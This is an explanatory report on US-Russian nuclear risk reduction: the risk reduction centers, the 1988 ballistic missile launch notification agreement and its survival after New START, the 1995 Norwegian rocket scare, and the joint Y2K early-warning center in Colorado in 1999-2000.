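The best-known goodwill message dates from the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, and officials worried that Russia would take the preparations as a threat. The military link to Moscow ran from the Pentagon and was down after a hijacked plane hit the building. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage therefore had the center tell its Russian counterpart that the United States had gone to DEFCON 3. The message included the words "This is not directed at Russia".

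DEFCON 3 is the middle of a five-step scale on which 1 is the highest alert, although the State Department's 2012 account describes it as the highest alert level of the American forces. Moving to DEFCON 3 was still a serious step, and Moscow had good reason to want an explanation.

Moscow had received no such explanation of the American takeoffs in November 1979. Unlike the 1976 codes, the goodwill clause can be used when there is no risk of nuclear war, so Armitage could send the message without first deciding whether there was one.

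It is hard to know how much difference the message made. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush, to offer help. The call suggests that Moscow understood the situation, but also shows that the two governments had other ways to talk. Relations were fairly good and the attacks were on television around the world, so an alert that began for a secret reason, during a quarrel with Russia, would have been a harder test.

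### After New START

Russia announced that it was suspending New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It then stopped sending its regular notices under the treaty. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping to persuade Russia to return. Both governments said they would continue to announce ballistic missile launches.

Officials told TIME that Russia would probably send less than 10% of the notices it had sent in 2019, which implies roughly a hundred a year or fewer. The tests continued every two hours, or more than 4,000 times a year, so they now make up nearly all of the contact between the two centers.

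New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's Foreign Ministry said the two countries were no longer bound by any obligations under it, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026). The expiry probably changed little at the centers, because Russia had stopped sending notices under the treaty three years earlier, but it ended any prospect that Russia would resume them. The 1987 agreement does not depend on New START, so the centers kept their legal basis.

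The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, reports that Russian officials have repeated their commitment to launch notices and to communication in a nuclear crisis. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia also agreed in February to restore high-level military contacts that had been suspended since late 2021.

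The American office has been called the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center since 2021, a name that reflects its work on conventional and chemical weapons and cyber incidents. It still handled notices on all of these around the clock when Gamberini described it in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (2024). The center remains in the State Department. In 2020 it belonged to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, according to the department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. It may now belong to the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, which the department had by 2026.

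Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced *H.R. 8086* in March 2026. The bill would establish the center by law and have it report directly to the under secretary for arms control. It would also require the center to have a linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Russian and Mandarin Chinese. The House referred the bill to its Foreign Affairs Committee, and the Congressional Research Service still described it as a proposal in November.

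### Would anyone use the centers in a crisis?

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that routine traffic makes the channel reliable in an emergency. Staff are always there to receive a message, know which agencies need it and can pass it on quickly. Officials have approved the formats in advance, so a routine notice does not have to wait for a senior leader. Gottemoeller was the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, so she is not neutral. But she and Zhukov admit there is little public evidence that the centers have prevented an accidental escalation.

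Besides the message of 2001, Gottemoeller and Zhukov rely on a case from 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian center. That is plausible, because the center is in the Ministry of Defense. But someone would still have had to pass the notice from the center to the radar crews, and in 1995 Russia failed to pass on a notice it had already received.

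A skeptic could argue that the center is a clerical office that leaders will bypass in a serious crisis, and the center's own figures give this some support. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin ordered a "special duty regime" for his nuclear forces, the American center recorded only 12 service and miscellaneous messages, including routine ones about maintenance, down from 27 in 2018. If the two governments used the centers to explain themselves during the invasion, they did so very rarely. The United States tried to calm matters mainly through its actions, postponing an ICBM test and leaving its own nuclear alert level unchanged.

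The hotline's history also suggests that test messages alone can keep a circuit and its operators ready, without routine traffic. Ury describes how American and Soviet operators kept the hotline working in the 1980s by sending hourly test messages, often light poetry or prose. Leaders could use the line when they wanted to, even though the operators had no treaty notices to send.

But staff don't have to translate a test message for the Pentagon, decide how urgent it is, or telephone a warning center about it. Treaty notices gave them practice at these tasks several times a day, but they have had far less practice with Russia since 2023. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly the centers translate messages and pass them on. These measurements would show whether a message could reach the people watching the radars in time, and whether the loss of New START traffic has slowed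 the centers down.

Presidents will probably not manage a crisis through the centers, and Reagan's directive did not create them for that purpose. The centers are more useful for sending short factual statements, like the 2001 message, that the other side's military needs to hear and a leader may be too busy to send. They are less suited to resolving a false alarm, because the side that sees phantom missiles has to decide to ask about them, and the agreement neither requires it to ask through the centers nor sets a deadline for the reply.

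## How does missile launch notification work, and why has it lasted?

On 31 May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of an ICBM or SLBM. The agreement has six short articles and does not limit either country's weapons. It has outlasted the Soviet Union and every treaty limiting the two countries' strategic forces, and Russian officials said in 2026 that it was still working.

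### Launches that nobody had to announce

Before 1988, the duty to announce a launch depended on where the missile was going. The 1971 agreement covered only launches toward the other side. It did not cover Soviet tests within the country, and arguably did not cover American tests from California to the Marshall Islands, which fly south-west across the Pacific.

A 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea filled part of the gap. It requires public warnings to ships and aircraft about dangerous activity on the high seas, including missile tests. But the State Department points out that these warnings only mark an area to avoid and need not identify the hazard, so a radar crew could not tell from one whether to expect a missile or gunnery practice.

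The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice of multiple ICBM launches, and of single launches in which the missile would leave the country's territory. President Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never took effect. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026), the fullest study of launch notices, says that SALT II also covered SLBMs, but the State Department's account of the treaty says it had no provisions for notifying SLBM launches. This was a serious omission, given the short flight times of SLBMs.

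| Type of launch | 1971 agreement | SALT II (never in force) | 1988 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ICBM that stays inside the country | No | No | Yes |
| One ICBM that leaves the country toward the other side | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One ICBM that leaves the country in another direction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several ICBMs | Only if they leave the country toward the other side | Yes | Yes |
| SLBM | Only if it flies toward the other side | No | Yes |

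President Reagan proposed in November 1982 that the two sides announce all launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range missiles. Soviet negotiators would not separate such measures from a treaty on strategic arms, according to Alberque and colleagues. The idea therefore went into the draft of that treaty, START, and by 1988 the two delegations had written very similar wording for it.

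START was not ready, so in mid-May 1988 the American side suggested signing its launch notification provisions separately. The Soviet side accepted on Sunday, 29 May, and handed over a draft much like the American one, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the agreement two days later at the Moscow summit.

The notification rules no longer covered intermediate-range missiles. The INF Treaty of December 1987 had just committed both countries to destroying their land-based ones, so a rule on announcing launches probably seemed pointless. That treaty collapsed in 2019, and the omission became important in 2024.

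### What the notice has to include

Under Article I of the State Department text, a notice must give the planned launch date, launch area and impact area. The two countries send these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

Article III sets out how precise each notice must be. For a launch from land, the notice must state the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only state a quarter of an ocean or a body of water such as a sea or bay, so the submarine's position stays secret. The notice must also give geographic coordinates for the impact area, either for the corners of a zone or for the center of a circle with a stated radius. The launching country decides the size of the impact area.

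The notice does not have to give the hour of launch, the type of missile or the number of warheads. Neither side has to report afterwards whether the launch took place. START, signed in 1991, added some technical details to the notice, including the radio frequencies on which the missile would broadcast its test data. It also required notice when a country used an ICBM or SLBM to put an object into space. START expired in December 2009.

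Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. The government does not have to send another notice if it cancels the launch or delays it within those four days.

The other articles allow for consultations and amendments and leave obligations under other agreements unchanged. The agreement has no end date, but either side can withdraw with 12 months' written notice.

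### A launch in March 2027

Suppose the US Air Force plans to fire an unarmed Minuteman III ICBM from Vandenberg, in California, toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands at 09:00 GMT on 9 March 2027. The American center must notify Moscow by 09:00 GMT on 8 March. Its message gives 9 March as the launch date, Vandenberg as the launch area, and an impact area such as a circle with a 100-kilometer radius around a point near the atoll.

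On 9 March a technical fault stops the countdown. The notice is still valid, so the Air Force can repair the missile and launch it on 11 March without notifying Moscow again. It can also cancel the launch without notifying Moscow. If it reschedules the launch for 09:00 GMT on 15 March, it must send a new notice by 09:00 GMT on 14 March.

The natural reading is that 9 March counts as the first day, so the notice runs through 12 March. The text is not quite clear on this, and someone could argue that the notice still covers a launch on 13 March, but a careful planner would send a new one.

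These rules suit the country doing the test but leave the other side's radar crew with some uncertainty. The Russian crew has to be ready for the missile at any hour over four days, and may never learn that the Air Force has called the test off. But if one missile rises from California on 11 March and heads for Kwajalein, the crew has good reason to think it is the announced test. A second missile, or one that turned north toward Russia, would not fit the notice. A large attack would also be hard to hide behind a false announcement, because it would look nothing like a single test.

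### One exercise a year

A large exercise can look like preparation for war, especially if bombers take part. On 23 September 1989 the two governments signed a second agreement that had begun as part of the START talks. According to NonPro Archive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, each side must give at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic forces exercise involving heavy bombers in each calendar year. The notice goes through the risk reduction centers. The agreement has been in force since 1 January 1990.

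This duty is weaker than the one for missile launches because it covers only one exercise a year, so a country that holds three need not announce the other two. Alberque and colleagues report that the two sides have regularly used the agreement to announce significant exercises, though they note that most compliance information is confidential.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a team of Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off the north-west coast of Norway, to study the northern lights. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum. But this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than the earlier ones. It was about the size of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched ballistic missile.

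Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) explains that one of the rocket's stages also stopped burning at about the height and speed Russian crews would have expected from a Trident. The rocket then coasted upward into the middle of the corridor that American ICBMs from North Dakota would use to reach Moscow.

Norway had given notice of the launch. On 21 December 1994 the scientists asked their Foreign Ministry to inform neighboring countries that it would take place between 15 January and 10 February. They could not give an exact date because they needed suitable weather. Even a crew that had received the notice would have had to keep it in mind throughout the 27-day window.

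Accounts differ on where the message stopped. In the Nuclear Museum's view, a bureaucratic error kept it from reaching any Russian officials, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov say it reached the Russian Foreign Ministry. *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Russian Defense Ministry's newspaper, wrote in 2014 that Norway had warned Russia officially and on time but that "something didn't work", as quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). A military newspaper had no obvious reason to defend Norway, so the message probably reached Moscow and stopped somewhere between the diplomats and the armed forces, though it is unknown which office failed to pass it on.

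The Russian radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The report reached a duty general on a terminal called Krokus, and he decided to send it on to the highest levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. Petrov had dismissed a warning of five missiles in 1983, but the general may have worried about even one, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could have blinded its radars just before a larger attack.

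In the usual account, the alarm then activated the three nuclear briefcases, which connect Russia's leaders to the system for ordering a launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that President Yeltsin, Defense Minister Pavel Grachev and General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, each received one. Yeltsin said publicly that he had used his briefcase for the first time. He said it instantly connected him with the defense minister and the generals he needed, and that they followed the rocket's whole flight together. Within minutes, officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, toward Spitsbergen.

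### How close did Russia come to launching?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The American arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost started by mistake, and that he believed senior Russian officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch. The US military's European Command has also written that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack".

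People who know the Russian system well are much less worried. Podvig told Russia Matters in 2020 that the alarm probably reached the command center of the early-warning forces but was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He said that Russia did not plan to respond to a single missile, and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory. He rated the danger at about three out of ten. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defense Ministry, said he saw no danger at all.

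Podvig also finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Russia's army was doing badly in Chechnya. Within two days of the launch, the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's nuclear strength. The officers who ran the warning system may also have had a reason to draw attention to the episode. *Izvestia* reported in 1997 that they were resisting a plan to put them under the Strategic Missile Forces, and the rocket gave them a chance to show Yeltsin how useful they were.

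Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, takes a position between these two. He wrote in 1997 that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and the system automatically sent the alert to Yeltsin's briefcase. But officers lowered the alert within minutes, and it reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases.

Those who doubt that Russia nearly launched have the better case. Cirincione offered his claim about the generals' advice as a belief, and if Sokov is right, nobody had alerted the men who would have fired the missiles. It is harder to say whether the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. Podvig relies on his knowledge of the system and conversations with people who worked with it, while Yeltsin had political reasons to exaggerate. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that the details had still not been officially disclosed ten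 years after the launch.

The 1988 agreement did not apply to the rocket, since Norway was not a party to it and a research rocket is neither an ICBM nor an SLBM. The agreement would not have covered an identical launch by American scientists from Alaska either. The incident increased interest in a wider notification system, which the two governments agreed to on paper in 2000.

### After Russia suspended New START

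In October 2023, months after Russia stopped sending its New START notices, its Foreign Ministry said it was still announcing ballistic missile launches, the state news agency TASS reported. Alberque and colleagues, who cite the TASS report, found no reported disruption in the launch notices since 1988.

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at an aerospace plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh said Russia had notified the United States "briefly before the launch, through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of Oreshnik missile strike before attack on Dnipro*. The United States had already warned Ukraine and its allies that Russia might test such a missile.

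The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the next day that the Russian risk reduction center had sent an automated warning 30 minutes before the launch, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. He added that Russia had no duty to send one, because the Oreshnik was an intermediate-range missile.

He was probably right about the 1988 agreement. It covers only ICBMs and SLBMs, and the Pentagon also called the Oreshnik an intermediate-range missile. But Singh said its design was based on the RS-26 Rubezh, which she described as an ICBM, according to Gulf Times' *Russia Informed US of Ballistic Missile Attack on Ukraine* (2024). The 1988 text doesn't define an ICBM. Later treaties put the line at a range of more than 5,500 kilometers, so the United States could have questioned whether the Oreshnik's range made it an ICBM, but it did not do so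 in public. If the agreement had applied, 30 minutes' notice would have been a clear breach.

Two days later Peskov went further, claiming that no document at all obliged Russia to give notice, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. That claim is slightly less certain, because Article 4 of the 1971 agreement has no minimum range and the missile did leave Russian territory. But Dnipro is west of the launch site, while the shortest path to the United States runs over the far north, so it is hard to argue that the missile flew in America's direction.

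Peskov described the warning both as automatic and as a responsible act by Russia. It seems unlikely to have been fully automatic, since someone would still have had to enter information about a secret strike into the center's computer. More likely, officials chose to send the message and the center's equipment transmitted it. The warning resembles Armitage's goodwill message of September 2001.

Russia had a good reason to warn Washington, because American satellites were certain to see the launch and their operators might briefly have wondered whether the missile was an ICBM. According to Janes, Singh attributed early disagreement about what Russia had fired to the similar flight paths and high trajectories of intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles. Half an hour's notice was enough to prevent uncertainty among the satellite operators, but too short for Ukraine to do much with the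 information if Washington passed it on. A full day's notice with the coordinates of the impact area would have revealed the target.

### After New START expired

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), as quoted by Alberque and colleagues, lists the launch and exercise agreements as "in force independent of New START". This confirms their legal status but doesn't show how well Russia has observed them. The department's next report was due in April 2026, and in May Alberque and colleagues still considered a mention of the launch agreement in it to be evidence to watch for.

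On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that the two countries should keep announcing their launches. That duty came from the 1988 agreement and did not need renewing, though he spoke as if it came from New START.

A month later, on 5 March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the 1988 agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). Russia tested the Sarmat, a heavy ICBM, in 2026. Peskov said Russia had notified the United States and other countries through its risk reduction center, according to Mail.ru's *Россия уведомила США и другие страны об испытаниях «Сармата»*.

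In August the United States and 40 other countries called for wider use of launch notices. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, asked countries to announce launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and space launch vehicles. The text published by Latvia's Foreign Ministry specifies at least 24 hours' notice. According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), Russia's Foreign Ministry called the demands legally unsound and muddled, but said the appeal was not aimed at Russia, which already exchanges such notices with the United States. Russia was thus defending the 1988 arrangement while attacking an American proposal to extend the practice to other countries.

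Most of this evidence comes from Russian officials, who have an interest in looking responsible. The lack of American complaints is better evidence. American satellites can detect a Russian ICBM launch whether or not Russia announces it, and American officials have publicly accused Russia of violating both the INF Treaty and New START. They would probably also have complained if Russia had begun to launch ICBMs without notice. Still, a single late or incomplete message might never become public.

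### Why has it lasted?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail because the parties don't share enough security interests. The 1988 agreement fits the first description well. It covers two kinds of missile and requires three facts about each launch. It has no inspections, and neither side has to give up a weapon or cancel a test.

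Launch notification may have lasted partly because a notice reveals little, since the other side will see the missile anyway. New START notices gave the other side information about the movement and status of weapons that it might not have been able to follow otherwise, so a government could withhold them to apply pressure. Launch notices are also easy to send, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because New START notices were easy to send too and Russia stopped sending them.

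A day's warning still gives the other side time to send ships and aircraft to watch the test. China has cited intelligence gathering as a reason for refusing a similar agreement with the United States. The 1988 terms reduce this risk by letting the testing country choose the size of the impact area and conceal a submarine's position. Washington and Moscow have also watched each other's tests for decades, so they probably have less to lose than China does.

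Launch notification benefits both countries fairly equally, because both test missiles regularly and have warning crews who might misread a test. The sender also benefits directly, because it would be the target if the other side mistook its test for an attack. The Oreshnik warning is good evidence that this benefit matters. Russia sent it during a war, to a government that was arming its enemy, and said it had no duty to do so.

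Reciprocity also seems to help. In 2008 Russia suspended its notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary multinational scheme, complaining in part that the United States was not complying. It kept sending notices under the 1988 agreement, as did the United States. Each side can see the other's launches, so it can check that it is getting notices in return.

The decision to take the launch notices out of START in May 1988 may have mattered as much as any of this. If the notices had stayed in START, they would have lapsed with it in 2009 unless the two sides had negotiated them again. A new version inside New START would have been subject to Russia's suspension in 2023 and then the treaty's expiry. Because the notices were in a separate agreement with no end date, they needed no further negotiation, and a government that wanted to end them would have had to give a year's written notice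 and take the blame.

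## What did the joint center of New Year 2000 do?

For about two weeks around New Year 2000, American and Russian officers sat together at an air base in Colorado and watched the same screens for missile launches. In September 1998, the two countries' presidents had agreed in principle to exchange sensor data, which, unlike launch notices, might disprove a false alarm.

### The joint statement of September 1998

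In *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches and Early Warning*, Clinton and Yeltsin (1998) set the goal of a continuous exchange of information, from each side's own warning system, on launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles. Their reasons were that ballistic missiles were spreading to more countries and that a false warning of attack might cause a real launch.

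The statement, signed in Moscow on 2 September, left most practical questions open. It mentioned only the "possible establishment" of a jointly run center separate from the two countries' national warning centers. Experts were also to study a scheme for any country to announce its launches in advance. Russia first had to reach agreement on its "international obligations" concerning warning data, which probably meant its arrangements with the former Soviet republics that hosted some of its radars.

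The day before the signing, Robert Bell of President Clinton's National Security Council staff gave more detail in the White House's *Press Briefing by Robert Bell, Special Assistant to the President* (1998). The two sides would exchange satellite and ground-radar data on shorter-range missiles as well as ICBMs and SLBMs, almost in real time. Each country would process its own data before passing it on. If the two governments built a joint center, officers there could answer questions about each other's data.

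A reporter asked Bell several times whether a government could leave out a particular launch. This mattered because a screen showing no launches is reassuring only if the sender can't omit any. Bell would not speculate. Edward Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, said omitting launches was "not the general direction" and that the experts still had to decide which facts about each launch to share.

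Bell hoped the exchange would be working before Clinton left office in January 2001. Russia clearly needed it, since its radar at Skrunda in Latvia had shut down the day before the briefing. The title of the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Summit Brings Two Minor Arms Control Agreements* suggests that outside observers were less impressed.

### What could go wrong at midnight

Many computers stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew how all the world's computer systems would react to this fault, known as the Year 2000 problem or Y2K. The most alarming fear was that it would cause a computer to launch a nuclear missile. Both governments dismissed this. Warner testified in the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K & Russia* (2000) that he thought a fault would more probably lock up the launch system.

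Officials took the danger to the warning systems more seriously. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, American officials said a glitch might make a Russian satellite send false data or shut down. A shutdown could be as frightening as a false report. Peter Pry, by then on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, told The Washington Times (1999) that the danger of a computer fault had been greatly exaggerated. But he worried that if a radar failed, Russian generals might wonder whether this was the first wave of an attack. Peter Verga, a Pentagon official, expected that any radar failure would simply be due to a local power cut.

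The lines that officers would use to clear up such a mistake were also at risk. Seven direct links connected the two governments, including the presidents' line and the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Technical experts found faults that would have kept six of the seven from working fully during the date change. Some were in the Russian ground station, and others were in commercial software on both sides. The United States agreed to supply new software and workstations, and the two governments discussed backup circuits and emergency satellite terminals. These faults were the best-documented Y2K danger to nuclear stability, and the two sides could deal with them without a joint center.

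The permanent center that the presidents had in mind could not be ready in time. At talks in Moscow on 18 and 19 February 1999, Warner's delegation therefore proposed a temporary one in Colorado Springs, near the headquarters of U.S. Space Command, which ran the American warning satellites. Russian staff officers suggested that Russia might supply data too. A week later Warner said he had no official answer yet, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US and Russia Cooperate on 'Millenium Bug' Nuclear Threat* (1999). But the next day the Pentagon's news service reported that Russia had accepted (Garamone 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*).

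### Broken off over Kosovo

On 2 March Vladimir Dvorkin, of the Russian Defense Ministry, told reporters that the risk of a wrong decision was higher when international tension rose, and that tension needed to ease in Iraq and Yugoslavia. On 24 March NATO began bombing Yugoslavia because of Yugoslavia's campaign in Kosovo. Two days later the Russian Defense Ministry said it was withdrawing from all Y2K projects with the United States. The two governments had stopped working on the center that was supposed to help them deal with false alarms at a time when, by Dvorkin's reasoning, a false alarm had become more dangerous.

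Some technical contacts survived. The experts working on the direct links stayed in touch through the spring, when they identified the faults. Warner also told the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that Russia had continued to take part in the American program to secure and dismantle its old weapons. Moscow apparently distinguished between practical work it needed and a very visible joint project with the American military.

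The bombing ended in June, and Warner met the deputy chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Manilov, in August. In Moscow on 13 September, Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Russian counterpart, Igor Sergeyev, signed a document on the temporary center. It was a joint statement of intent rather than a treaty, according to the Pentagon announcement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia Y2K Centre* (1999). *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reported that Sergeyev said at the meeting that the dispute over Kosovo had thrown relations "way back". Cohen also promised to tell the Russians about other worrying events, such as an aircraft straying across a border because of a computer fault.

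By then, Russia had retreated from an early plan to send an American team to a center near Moscow while Russians came to Colorado, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *JOINT RUSSIAN-U.S. MILITARY EFFORT REFLECTS ONGOING TENSIONS*. Russia had also declined to supply its own warning data. Warner said the talks had not gone far enough to persuade Russia to share the data, while another American defense official said the Russians did not want to show their system's strengths and weaknesses.

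The general weaknesses of Russia's warning system were already publicly known. Steven Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons, told The Washington Times that Russia had lost many of its radars when the Soviet Union broke up and that its satellites had wide gaps in coverage. But a continuous feed might have shown the Americans exactly where and when those gaps occurred, which would be very useful to an attacker.

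### The room at Peterson

The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability occupied a room on the second floor of an office building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs, with clusters of desks with computers, a large video display and a red telephone with a secure line to Russia. The United States paid for the project, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIA, UNITED STATES REACH AGREEMENT ON MISSILE EARLY WARNING CENTER*. Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999) reported that defense officials expected it to cost about $8 million, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side*, by a reporter who visited at New Year, gave a figure of $4.5 million.

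The Americans finished testing the center in late November. The joint watch began on 30 December, ran around the clock and was due to end on 15 January. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators.

Sources differ on how many Russian officers came. In September, American officials expected about 20. Scoblic's *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia* gave 18 shortly before they were due to arrive on 21 December. The Jamestown Foundation's figure of 19 is probably the best, since it dates from after New Year. The officers' stay lasted only weeks, although The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* describes Russian officers using a command center in Colorado Springs "for months" at the end of 1999.

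NORAD, working under Cheyenne Mountain 12 miles away, processed the data from American satellites and radars and passed the results to the center. For each launch, the crew would learn when and where the rocket took off, its heading, when and where it would land, its booster type, and whether it was alone or one of several. Some of these facts would be especially useful in judging an alarm. In 1983, for example, Petrov had relied on the number of missiles.

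If the display showed a launch, the American and Russian officers were supposed to discuss it and tell Moscow what they had found. The Americans could speak to NORAD, and the Russians could speak to a command center in Moscow, which could also call them. Russia provided no electronic data, but its officers could describe over the telephone what Russian sensors had detected.

If a Russian satellite had reported five missiles rising from Montana at midnight, the duty officer in Moscow could have telephoned a Russian colleague in Colorado and asked what the American display showed. The colleague could have questioned the American beside him and answered in Russian. This could have saved minutes by avoiding the translation and presidential approval that could slow a hotline exchange.

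The crews also tried out a secure website where the two countries could post their planned launches. Lieutenant Colonel Jon Wicklund, who wrote the center's operating procedures, compared the site to the first version of Microsoft Windows, which users had to test before anyone could improve it.

The center was therefore a much reduced version of what Bell had described in 1998.

| | Plan of September 1998 | Center of New Year 2000 |
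|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Satellites and radars of both countries | American satellites and radars; Russian information by voice |
| Processing | Each country processes its own data | NORAD processes the data |
| Launches covered | Ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles worldwide | The same, but only launches of 500 kilometers or more |
| Joint staff | Possible | Three American and three Russian officers per crew |
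| Advance notice of launches | A scheme open to all countries | Trial of a website for American and Russian launches |
| Duration | Continuous | About two weeks |

Bruce Blair, by then at the Brookings Institution, called the center "just a Band-Aid". He argued that it distracted from Russia's weakening control over its nuclear arsenal. He also pointed out that the Russian officers would see only processed signals, so Moscow might have to choose between its own data and American assurances, a problem with any shared warning data.

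American commanders also worked with processed data, and the 1998 plan provided for processing on both sides, so it was not a special restriction on the Russians. Blair was more convincing about the limits of a temporary center, which could not replace a missing satellite or give Russian leaders more time to decide. Representative Ed Markey of Massachusetts wanted to use the Y2K problem to open talks on permanently taking both countries' nuclear forces off alert, which would have directly addressed the shortage of time.

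Warner told the senators that the Pentagon considered a serious failure extremely unlikely. He said the center would calm the public and add a safeguard during an uncertain period, but he didn't claim that it would solve these problems.

Using only American data also had a drawback. Blair later said that the American and Russian systems together would be 20 to 70 percent better at detecting launches than either one alone, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Russians in Colorado gained data from a second set of sensors, while the Americans gained little more than a telephone line to people who could explain what Russia was doing.

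### Three Scuds and a resignation

Midnight reached Moscow at 4 p.m. Washington time on 31 December. The crews detected no unexpected ballistic missile activity anywhere in the world that night. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Yeltsin's resignation as president did surprise them, and it gave the Russian officers a new commander-in-chief while they were on duty at an American base.

The only known launches were three Scuds, short-range ballistic missiles that Russian troops fired at Chechnya during Russia's war against separatists there. Space Command's satellites detected the firing, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud*, which mentions only one missile. American officials quickly told reporters that the firing was part of the war and had nothing to do with Y2K. An unnamed defense official said detecting Scuds fired into Chechnya had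 become routine.

The Scuds flew well under 500 kilometers, so the crews had no duty to report them. The Los Angeles Times credited the joint teams with the detection, but it is unclear whether the missiles appeared on the center's own display or only on Space Command's. No public account describes the officers discussing the missiles or telephoning Moscow. There was little to clear up, since Russian troops had fired them and the Americans knew what they were for.

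The episode does show the value of a clear threshold. An officer in Colorado had to judge only how far a missile would fly, while a government applying the 1971 agreement had to judge the risk of nuclear war. The limit kept a regional war from filling the screens with launches that threatened neither country, and it spared the Russian officers an awkward conversation about Chechnya.

The American systems also had few problems. *Commands smoothly transition to 2000* (Nouis, 2000) reported on 4 January that Space Command, NORAD and Air Force Space Command had seven minor faults in about 440 systems. Some space surveillance sites moved to the right day but still displayed 1999, and staff corrected the year by hand. General Richard Myers, the head of Space Command, called the date change essentially "a non-event" in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefings* (2000).

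It is hard to tell whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small all along. Much less is known about how the Russian warning system performed. No false alarm from it is publicly known, but a crew could have dealt with a blank screen or a wrong date without telling anyone abroad.

### How much did it prove?

The center showed that American and Russian officers could monitor warning data together. They agreed on which facts to share and staffed a common room around the clock, and the American military did not have to open its main warning center to the Russians. They did this nine months after Russia walked out of the talks, while the two governments were quarreling over Chechnya and American plans for missile defense.

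The Americans also finished the center quickly, with testing complete less than three months after Cohen and Sergeyev signed their statement. But the United States had paid for it, built it on its own territory and supplied all the electronic data, while Russia only had to send about twenty officers. So the project was weak evidence that Russia would host Americans or let them see what its satellites and radars detected.

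No false alarm tested the center, so nobody in Moscow had to decide, with a few minutes left, whether to believe a colleague looking at an American screen. The most useful figure would be how long it took to send a question from Moscow to Colorado and get an answer, including any delay for translation or consulting NORAD. The officers may have measured this in rehearsals, but neither side appears to have published the result.

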